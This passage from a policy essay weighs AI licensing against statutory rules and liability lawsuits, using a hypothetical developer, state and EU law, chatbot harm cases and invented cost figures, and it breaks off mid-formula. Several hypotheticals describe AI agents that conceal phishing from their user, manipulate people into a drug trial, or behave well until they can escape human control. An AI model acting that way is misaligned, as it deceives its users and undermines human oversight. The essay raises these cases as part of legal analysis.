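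The state laws also lack a quick way to stop a dangerous release. If Larkfield published a thorough report showing that its model could help amateurs build a biological weapon, and its framework allowed the release, it would have met its main duties under SB 53. The Attorney General might find grounds to intervene under consumer law or another statute, but SB 53 provides only for fines. Pending federal bills would create a power to block a model.

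### Where the EU comes close to licensing

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It therefore doesn't have to rely on the provider's own tests, as the American states largely do.

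The Commission can then ask a provider to reduce the risk or, under the European Commission's *Article 93*, to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Although the article calls this a request, few companies would treat it as optional, because a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover. For a model already on sale, this would have much the same effect as suspending or revoking a license.

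The provider still doesn't need permission to begin, so a model stays on the market until the Commission acts. The Commission also has to justify itself more than the US Commerce Department did in June. When it requests access to a model, it must give reasons and a deadline. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

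These safeguards protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they could slow the process in an emergency. A provider that disputed the danger could keep its model on sale during the dispute and risk a fine.

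## What can lawsuits prevent or repair?

If Larkfield breaks SB 53, any fine goes to the state of California, so people its model has injured have to sue to recover their losses.

*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives an example of harm that victims might sue over. A user tells an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself, to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way to make money is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Suppose the agent runs on Larkfield's model and a retired teacher loses her savings.

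### The teacher's claim, step by step

The teacher would probably sue Larkfield for negligence. She would first have to show that Larkfield owed her a duty of care. This is usually the easy part, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that the duty does not depend on a contract. Larkfield can owe it to the teacher even though she has never used its model, as long as the danger to people like her was foreseeable.

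Next she must prove a breach, meaning that Larkfield was careless. Weil, a law professor, expects courts to look at this narrowly. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. A court would similarly ask whether Larkfield used well-established safety techniques, but probably not whether it should have released such a poorly understood agent at all. If Larkfield did everything that careful developers do, the teacher loses.

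The third step, causation, may be the hardest. The teacher may never find out that an AI system wrote the email, let alone which one. If she does, Larkfield can blame the company that built the agent on top of its model. She also has to show that the precaution Larkfield neglected would have prevented the theft.

If the user had told the agent to steal, Larkfield could argue that the user's crime, not its own carelessness, was the legal cause of the loss. Courts now tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have publicly warned about misuse for years. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have, for policy reasons, shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings. Courts in different states could likewise reach different results for AI companies.

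The teacher must also have suffered damage that the law recognizes. Stolen savings are easy to measure, although some courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Nobody could easily sue over an election distorted by AI-generated lies, because the harm to any one voter is too vague.

If a plaintiff wins, the usual remedy is compensatory damages, which are meant to put her back where she was before the harm. A court can also add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct, or issue an injunction ordering the defendant to do something or stop doing it. A lawsuit can take years. Most viable claims settle before judgment, so courts get few chances to decide what a careful AI developer should do.

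### Suing over the product or the activity

Product liability focuses on what the company sold rather than how it behaved. The teacher would argue that the model had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning. States differ on how strict this liability is, and many tests for a defective design resemble negligence because they depend on whether a safer design was practical. She would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts most often said software was not a product, unless it came inside a physical object.

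Strict liability would help her more, because she would not have to prove carelessness. It covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. They would consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, and how valuable and how common the activity is. But courts are reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous, and they seldom apply strict liability once a dangerous object has left its maker's hands. It is therefore more likely to cover a worm that escapes during testing than an agent that a customer is running.

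| Claim | What the teacher must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Larkfield failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her loss | Finding a standard precaution that would have worked |
| Product liability | The model is a product, and a defect in its design or warnings caused her loss | Unsettled law on whether software is a product |
| Strict liability | Developing the model was abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused her loss | Courts rarely recognize new dangerous activities |

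She has to prove causation whichever claim she brings.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling on these questions came from a case about a companion chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed an intense bond with one of Character.AI's chatbots. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Garcia blamed the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards, and her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices.

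In May 2025 the judge let the case proceed. The defendants had argued that a chatbot is a service and so falls outside product liability law. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that the judge rejected this argument because Garcia was complaining about features of the app, such as the lack of an age check, and not about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The judge was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

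Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because the judge accepted the product label for claims about design features, at a stage when courts assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. No court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

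No court is likely to decide that now. A filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and did not immediately disclose the terms, according to ABC 17 News. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement can compensate a family and push a company to change its product, but it isn't an admission or a finding of liability.

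### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases beside it

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies causing his death. In a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it instead blames Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other things.

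*Raine* is now part of a group of lawsuits called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the lawsuits that one San Francisco judge will manage together before trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12 lawsuits, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Coordination avoids repeating the same pretrial work but does not decide who is right. *Raine* appears not to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

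The plaintiffs use several standards to argue what a careful developer would have done. In four of the eight cases in the original request for coordination, they cite California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide and argue that breaking it is itself negligence. In a suit filed in October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, rely on OpenAI's own rulebook. They allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication and urged her not to tell her doctors. The rulebook forbids the model to reproduce copyrighted text whatever the user wants, but gives its guidance on medical advice less force. Her parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the limit that would have saved her, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI has since discontinued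 the model she used, and the allegations are unproven.

The most relevant cases for catastrophic misuse concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. Victims' families and survivors claim that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman. OpenAI replies that it isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on November 25 OpenAI was again asking the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the court accepts OpenAI's arguments, someone injured in an AI-assisted cyberattack would have a hard time suing the developer in that court.

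Plaintiffs have had more success against social media companies. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harming a child. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had hurt her regardless of what anyone posted, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). The finding about design matters because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, often protects websites from suits over what their users post. Meta expects to win on appeal. An AI company is in a different position from a social media company because its own model generates the text.

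### The states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general are suing under consumer protection statutes. A state has to prove that the company misled the public or treated it unfairly, but generally doesn't have to prove that a deception caused a particular person's death.

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that the company sold ChatGPT as safe while knowing it could cause serious harm, and it wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a suit. They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Texas sued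 on October 23 (Brewer, 2026, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The claims in all ten complaints are allegations rather than findings. OpenAI points to the safeguards it has added, including parental controls, and wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

In a case closer to licensing, Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI because some of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be psychiatrists with Pennsylvania medical licenses. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026) points out that nearly every state licenses professionals and so could bring a similar suit. But this legal theory applies only when a chatbot claims to be a licensed professional, so it would not cover a model that helped someone attack a power grid.

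Florida has gone furthest toward using a lawsuit to prevent harm. On September 28 its attorney general asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Bloomberg Law interpreted this as a demand that OpenAI get authorization before releasing new models, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. Such an order would work much like a license, except that it would bind only one company and a judge would have to supervise it. The company replied that it had already suspended training of its most capable models, so Florida's request did not cause the pause.

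Several advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have since asked a San Francisco court to go further. They argue that California's law on unfair business practices lets judges block the development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude because of the danger to society. Their suit relies partly on harm that has not happened yet. Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată* reports that Florida's request was still undecided when the groups sued. An injunction can in principle stop a dangerous project before anyone is hurt, but the judge would need legal authority for it and evidence of the danger, and would not have a regulator's staff or testing laboratory.

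### A harm bigger than the company

The families' suits concern harms that a large AI company could pay for. Damages work much less well for a catastrophe, as Shavell's model predicts for any company that might cause more harm than its assets could cover. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could take a precaution that costs $1 billion. The precaution would reduce the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving to society is

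0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion

so the developer ought to take it. But the developer can't lose more than it has. Its own expected saving is

0.005 × $50 billion = $0.25 billion

which is a quarter of the cost. A developer that cares only about money declines the precaution, even if everyone knows it will lose the lawsuit.

The company would need to be worth at least $200 billion before the precaution paid for itself. If victims could prove their case only half the time, that figure would rise to $400 billion. Some AI companies have very high valuations, but these reflect expected profits, and much of that value would disappear after a catastrophe, when victims tried to collect. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider full liability unfair or undesirable. The developer would pay no damages for a harm that destroyed the courts or killed everyone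 who could sue.

### Charging for the near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. He imagines an AI system that has trouble recruiting volunteers for a risky drug trial and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but the case also shows that the system deceives people in ways neither its developer nor its user intended.

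The invented figures show how this could work. Suppose ten such near misses happen for every catastrophe, and the $1 billion precaution reduces both in proportion. After a catastrophe, the developer would be unable to pay $450 billion of the damages. The courts could charge a tenth of that, $45 billion, for each near miss. The precaution prevents 0.05 near misses on average (ten times 0.005), so the developer now saves

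0.05 × $45 billion + $0.25 billion = $2.5 billion

and the precaution is worth taking. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, an award of $450 million each time would be enough. With only two, each award would have to be $225 billion, which the developer could not pay. It would then save at most $0.75 billion and decline the precaution again.

The method therefore depends on frequent warnings. Weil accepts this and says that if warnings are rare, society may need to require approval before release, as it does for drugs. He also points out that an AI system with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system would cause few near misses or none, so the method is weakest against the danger that worries him most. Even with ten warnings, a single $45 billion award would leave the developer with $5 billion and little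 to lose from the next accident.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and a developer that followed every standard practice is neither malicious nor reckless. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution would seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the injuries in the drug trial came to $20 million, a $45 billion award would be 2,250 times as large. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, but it could not remove the constitutional limit.

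### Frazier's objections

In the AI Frontiers article, Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that it is too early to rely on tort law. His objections concern liability for AI in general, not Weil's punitive damages. Safety practices are still changing, and judges without technical training could shape the industry in ways they don't intend. If states pass their own liability laws, developers will face dozens of versions of vague terms such as "unreasonable risk". Large companies can hire lawyers to deal with this more easily than small ones can. Frazier would prefer clear federal rules.

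Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. A regulator has to decide how dangerous AI is before writing a rule or approving a model, and experts disagree widely about that. Under strict liability, nobody has to settle that disagreement in advance, because each developer acts on its own estimate and pays if it is wrong. Weil also thinks strict liability avoids the problem of different state rules, because it doesn't tell companies what precautions to take, though he accepts that there is a case for a single federal liability law.

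Weil's argument is stronger for ordinary harms, where a court can see the injury and put a price on it. His proposal for punitive damages is more vulnerable to Frazier's point about expertise, because the court would have to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil wants researchers to develop methods for making these estimates. Until they do, two juries could look at the same near miss and reach figures billions of dollars apart.

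Another worry is that strict liability will discourage useful AI. Weil replies that developers and their customers will go ahead if the benefits exceed the risks, and that customers will pay higher prices to cover the damages. This is less convincing when many of the benefits go to people who pay nothing, as with a medical discovery that other companies can copy. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) would apply the same law to harm whether a person or a machine caused it. But his examples are mostly about bias in decisions such as hiring, where existing law already gives the victim someone to sue.

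### Making developers buy insurance

Compulsory insurance would make more money available for victims. It could also improve the developer's incentives if the insurer charged less for a safer model. In the invented example, the $50 billion developer would need another $150 billion of cover before the precaution was worth its cost. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the developer had taken the precaution, the premium would be the same either way, and insurance would give the developer no new reason to be careful.

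To set the amount of cover, regulators would have to estimate the most harm a model was likely to do. Insurers would need similar estimates to set their premiums. Weil thinks this will require better evaluations, which the designers of licenses also lack. He also doubts that any plausible policy could cover an accident that killed a million people.

Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US plant operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and the law caps what they owe beyond that. Weil rejects a cap for AI because it would protect companies from the largest risks. Without a cap, however, developers might be unable to get insurance. If the law banned uninsured models, an insurer could keep a model off the market by refusing to cover it, much as a licensing agency could by refusing a license, but the insurer would have no duty to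 give reasons or consider the public benefit.

### Proposals to change the law

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, a 2025 proposal that Weil helped design, would make it much easier for the retired teacher to win. She would have to show that the agent's conduct would be unlawful if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable even if it had been careful. Since theft and fraud usually require intent, the bill would let a court presume that the agent had the same state of mind the court would infer from a human's conduct, though the developer could try to rebut that presumption. The teacher would still have to trace the email to the agent.

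The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

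These rules address the steps where an American plaintiff is most likely to fail. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but a business can't use it to claim for its own losses. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defense could matter a great deal for frontier models, because developers often don't know what their models can do.

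A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who sued for negligence. Claimants could have asked a court for evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases the court would have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. It would also have covered some losses that product liability does not, such as those from discrimination. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims in Europe therefore still depend on each country's law.

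## When is licensing better than rules and lawsuits, and when is it worse?

A court can order Larkfield to repay the retired teacher's savings, but no award could compensate a country for an engineered pandemic. Frontier AI might cause either, so under Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation, the better choice depends on the harm.

### Shavell's variables and frontier AI

Developers know far more than officials about their own models, including what data went into them and how they performed on internal tests. Shavell argues that such an advantage favors liability. But developers don't fully understand their models. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a model can acquire a dangerous ability that nobody predicted and that testers miss. Officials may also know things that developers don't, such as which details in a chatbot's answer would help a weapons designer. A regulator that saw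 every company's test results could notice patterns that no single company can see.

The next two variables, whether the developer can pay and whether victims can find out whom to sue, depend on the harm. A large developer, like the hypothetical $50 billion company, could pay for the teacher's loss but not for a catastrophe. Victims of an AI-written scam may never find out whom to sue, but a disaster that starts in a well-known company's laboratory would be easier to trace.

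Lawsuits usually cost less than licensing, because a court examines a company's conduct only after harm. Shavell (2012) showed this with restaurants, which are common and rarely burn down. But there are few frontier models. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026. If a thorough review cost $30 million (an invented figure), reviewing all of them would cost $510 million. That is a lot for a regulator, but little compared with the damage from a catastrophe that costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

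Reason's *Did Chuck Schumer Just Come Out Against Top-Down AI Licensing?* uses cost to argue for lawsuits. It cites an estimate of $443 billion for the US tort system in 2020, from a legal reform institute at the US Chamber of Commerce, and one of $1.927 trillion for federal regulation, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. Both organizations have an interest in the answer. The second figure covers federal regulation in general, so the estimates don't show what licensing a few AI models would cost. Comparing costs also leaves out the harm that each system prevents.

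The article's better argument is that courts act on evidence of actual harm and can fit the remedy to the case, so a developer whose system hurts nobody pays nothing. That works well for harms that society can tolerate a few times while the courts learn. Catastrophes are too severe for that approach, so they call for some kind of regulation. Shavell's variables do not determine whether that regulation should be a license or a statutory rule.

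### Harm that no recall can reach

In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company developed a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze. Massengill shipped 633 crates, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the remaining 234 gallons. *Certified Safe* tells this story because the disaster led Congress to require evidence of safety before a new drug goes on sale.

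A statutory duty to test for toxicity might also have saved those patients, if Massengill had obeyed it. Approval adds a check that the company did the test. The case for that check is stronger for AI in one respect, because nobody can collect every copy of a model's weights once a developer publishes them or a thief copies them, whereas inspectors could collect the bottles.

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former Energy Department official, doubts that denying licenses would keep a dangerous capability from being developed. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he points out that researchers publish their methods, cloud companies rent out chips, and governments have military as well as economic reasons to keep developing AI. He would put more effort into protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023),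 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected training to become so cheap that licensing would gain a few years at most.

A delay of a few years could still be valuable. Software companies could use the time to fix flaws, and health agencies could use it to stockpile vaccines, which is the kind of preparation Koonin recommends. The delay helps most when defenders know what to do and can finish in time. It helps much less against a danger nobody knows how to counter, unless researchers find a defense during the delay.

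### Who has to produce the evidence

Licensing is the only one of the three approaches that puts the burden of proof on the company, so uncertainty about a model's safety counts against releasing it. This gives companies a strong reason to pay for good evidence.

Clinical trials show how much weaker a bare reporting duty can be than an approval requirement. Federal law requires sponsors of many trials to post the results in a public database. A 2020 investigation by Charles Piller in *Science* found that almost 55% of a sample of trials had broken the reporting rules. Sponsors could be fined thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone. By contrast, a company that withholds required trial results from an application for approval may be unable to sell the drug.

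Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting of powerful models because the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify for themselves that new cars meet federal safety standards. The government tests some cars afterward and can order a recall, so drivers rely on a statutory rule rather than a license.

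Regulators have good reasons to treat cars and medicines differently. Engineers have standard crash tests, a defect usually kills a few people at a time, and manufacturers can recall and repair the cars. Licensing is more useful where a company can easily hide a missing test and the harm comes quickly and is hard to reverse. Some frontier models may fit that description, but a model that only makes ordinary mistakes in its answers does not.

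### What the regulator would learn

Officials would learn about a model from a license application while they could still change how the developer trained or released it. A reporting rule could achieve much the same without giving them a veto. Koonin would require developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and let a government body read them in confidence. He compares this body to a bank examiner, who can demand changes before a problem becomes a public crisis. He also warns that such requirements can turn into paperwork that doesn't protect anyone.

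Nuclear power shows that a license does not guarantee that warnings reach the people who need them. The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was licensed and had been in commercial service for three months when about half its core melted in March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake. Davis-Besse was running at low power and escaped serious damage. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident found that the lesson from Davis-Besse had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

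Reports of near misses would be just as valuable to an AI regulator, which could easily fail to pass them on. In other ways, licensing AI looks harder than licensing nuclear power. Nuclear engineers could name the accident they most feared, a loss of cooling water, and calculate how a design would respond. Nobody has a comparable list of feared accidents for a general-purpose model. People can also copy a model in seconds, whereas a reactor stays at its licensed site. An AI agency would therefore learn less from an application than a nuclear agency does and would depend more on reports about models already in use.

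### Two developers in a race

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend another month on safety tests. The first to release wins customers from the other. The table shows one developer's profit, using invented figures. The other developer faces the same choice.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | $100 million | $70 million |
| **Developer skips the tests** | $130 million | $90 million |

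Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so both skip and each earns $90 million instead of the $100 million it would have earned if both had tested. A licensing authority that required the tests would remove the incentive to skip them, provided that nobody could release without its approval.

A rule could have the same effect if the expected fine were more than $30 million, the most that either developer could gain by skipping the tests. California's maximum fine is far too low, but the EU's could be high enough if officials were reasonably likely to discover that tests had been skipped. The race is therefore a good argument for licensing over weak rules, but a weaker one for licensing over strict rules.

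Neither a US license nor a US fine would hold back a developer that operates only abroad. Koonin argues that slowing Western companies alone would hand the lead to developers with less accountability. This problem is more serious when the lead is small, because a one-month review would use up most of a five-week lead but little of a one-year lead. Strict rules and liability can also slow a developer, but neither makes it wait for an official's approval.

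### Approving a model without a reliable test

A licensing agency has to decide what counts as proof of safety, and nobody has yet shown that any test can provide it for a frontier model. In 2026 OpenAI published a framework for governing frontier developers, and eight days later Anthropic proposed an FAA-style testing regime. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's framework covered preemption (federal law displacing state law) in far more detail than measurement methods, risk thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Leading developers are again asking for government oversight, as Altman did in 2023, but most of what would make that oversight work doesn't exist yet.

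AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects that AI models are not drugs. A drug company seeks approval for a particular dose to treat a particular disease, and a trial can reproduce those conditions. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, including some that its developer didn't anticipate.

The product also changes after approval. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update a model's weights almost weekly, so customers may soon be using a version that the licensing agency never tested. The FDA, which by August 2024 had authorized 950 medical devices that use AI, has begun to address this problem by approving manufacturers' plans for limited updates in advance. But each device has a narrow purpose, so officials know what to check after an update. For a frontier model, the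 licensing agency would have to decide which updates were large enough to need a new application.

An unreliable test can still reduce risk. Suppose 20 developers apply for licenses and one of the models is dangerous. The test catches a dangerous model 60% of the time, but it also fails 10% of the safe ones. On average, the agency then blocks 0.6 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones. The share of dangerous models among those on sale falls from 5% to

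0.4 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 2.3%

In this invented example, the test cuts the danger by more than half, but about three-quarters of the models refused a license are safe. Nobody knows the real figures. To measure a test's error rates, researchers would need a set of models they already knew to be safe or dangerous, and they have no such set for catastrophic risks. Approval could also make matters worse if customers took it as proof of safety and dropped their own precautions.

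Supporters of licensing can reply that if no test can show a model is safe, the developer can't prove it is safe either, and someone has to bear the risk. Rules and lawsuits mostly leave that risk with the public, because a model can be sold until someone proves a problem, while licensing puts it on the developer. That seems fair when the worst outcome is a catastrophe, but a regulator that demanded proof nobody could supply would in effect impose a ban.

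Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that setting up an agency and writing its standards would take months, if not years. *Certified Safe* treats better evaluations as urgent work that should start before any licensing law. Governments can fund this work before deciding whether to require licenses, and better evaluations would also help inspectors and courts.

### Newcomers, broadcasters and the 737 MAX

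Much of the cost of a license application doesn't depend on the company's size. A $50 million process would take 0.25% of annual revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% at one that earns $500 million. Such barriers can get very high, as in drug development. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) studied 63 of the 355 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018 and estimated a median cost of about $1.1 billion to bring one to market. Approval accounts for only part of that, because companies would do much of the research anyway.

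A compute threshold exempts the smallest developers from licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of cheap training is Falcon, an open model trained on 384 A100 chips in 60 days for what they estimate was less than $1 million. Even at full speed, those chips would have done only about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the *Certified Safe* threshold, so Falcon's developer would not have needed a license. But a company trying to catch up with the largest developers would have needed one, just when its competition became most valuable to customers.

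License holders can also gain influence over the agency that supervises them. *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024) is by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which has issued more than three million radio spectrum licenses. Broadcast licenses originally came with expectations about competition, fairness and diversity of voices. He says the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of those expectations, while the licenses made their holders rich and politically powerful. He would keep the standards and the expert agency from Altman's proposal, but not the license.

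Two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so a broadcasting regulator has to exclude somebody, but an AI regulator could license every company that met the standard. The political danger remains, since companies that already hold licenses would benefit from any new requirement that kept others out. Narayanan and Kapoor add that having few suppliers also creates a security risk. If thousands of applications run on the same model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them.

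Their essay also argues that licensing is unenforceable. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that licensing would entrench large companies, because a license requirement that everyone could ignore would keep no one out. Both claims could still be partly true if honest startups obeyed the law and fell behind while criminals trained models in secret.

Aviation offers evidence both for and against approval. In 2024, *Certified Safe* counted two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, in a system with more than ten million flights a year. That count predates the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people. It also leaves out two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft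 for 20 months.

Shreves's blog post *AI Alignment Is a Governance Problem* compares self-evaluation by AI developers to the FAA's decision to let Boeing's engineers evaluate the safety of the 737 MAX. The comparison is fair, though limited. *Certified Safe* suggests a similar delegation to trusted developers, and an AI agency with too few experts would have little choice but to delegate. The government's current AI testing center has a budget of $15 million according to Sexton, or $10 million according to the Associated Press. Either amount is less than the cost of a single review in the earlier example.

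Aviation's safety record does not show how much certification contributed to it, because pilot training, air traffic control, airlines' own procedures and the fear of lawsuits also make flying safer. Aircraft regulators also learned from crashes that each killed hundreds of people at most, whereas an AI catastrophe would do too much harm for regulators to learn this way.

### The cost to open models

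A requirement to monitor users would in effect stop developers from publishing the weights of licensed models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make AI less safe, because computer security has generally improved when outsiders could look for flaws. They want academics, companies and nonprofit groups to build and evaluate leading models. In April 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, though he accepted that this could change.

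The Brookings essay adds that open models would leave a large gap in any licensing system. While its author was at the Federal Communications Commission, officials shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy, since anyone can download a free model and modify it.

These objections matter most for models below the frontier, which the main proposals would exempt. For the most capable models, the argument about irreversible harm favors licensing, because publishing the weights is the only kind of release a developer cannot reverse. A regulator could compromise by letting a developer publish the weights after the model had run on the company's own servers for, say, a year without serious trouble. Independent researchers would have to wait, and small companies that build on open models would fall a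 year behind. A statutory rule can require precautions before publication without making every open developer ask for permission, so it restricts openness less but also gives less protection against a mistake.

### What a delay costs

Medicine provides the best-known example of harm from slow approval. The FDA first approved propranolol, a beta blocker used to treat heart conditions, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites expert estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. The essay was written to oppose approval, and the estimates are second-hand, but the basic problem is real. Patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know it, so delays draw less attention than the approval of a harmful drug.

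Refusing approval can also save lives. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, rejected the application to sell thalidomide in the United States, where the drug caused 17 abnormal births, compared with thousands in other countries. Estimates of the lives lost to delayed approvals need to account for the harm that refusals prevent.

Drug approval has also become much faster. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020) studied FDA approvals and regulations from 1983 to 2018. The median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, whereas a standard review took 10.1 months in 2018. But the share of new drugs supported by at least two main clinical trials fell from 81% in the mid-1990s to 53% two decades later. This suggests that part of the time saved came from accepting less evidence. It doesn't prove that the agency became careless, because some of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, for which large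 trials are difficult.

The AI Now Institute (2024) draws lessons from the FDA about acting before harm occurs, but does not treat it as a road map for AI. One reason to be careful with the comparison is that delay affects drugs and AI models differently. A good medicine stays useful for decades, while a competitor may overtake a frontier model within months, so a ten-month review would use up much of the model's commercial life. But a patient may have no alternative to a delayed drug, while users of a delayed AI model can usually keep using the previous one.

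A simple formula brings these considerations together. A license is worth having when

*d × H > c + vT*

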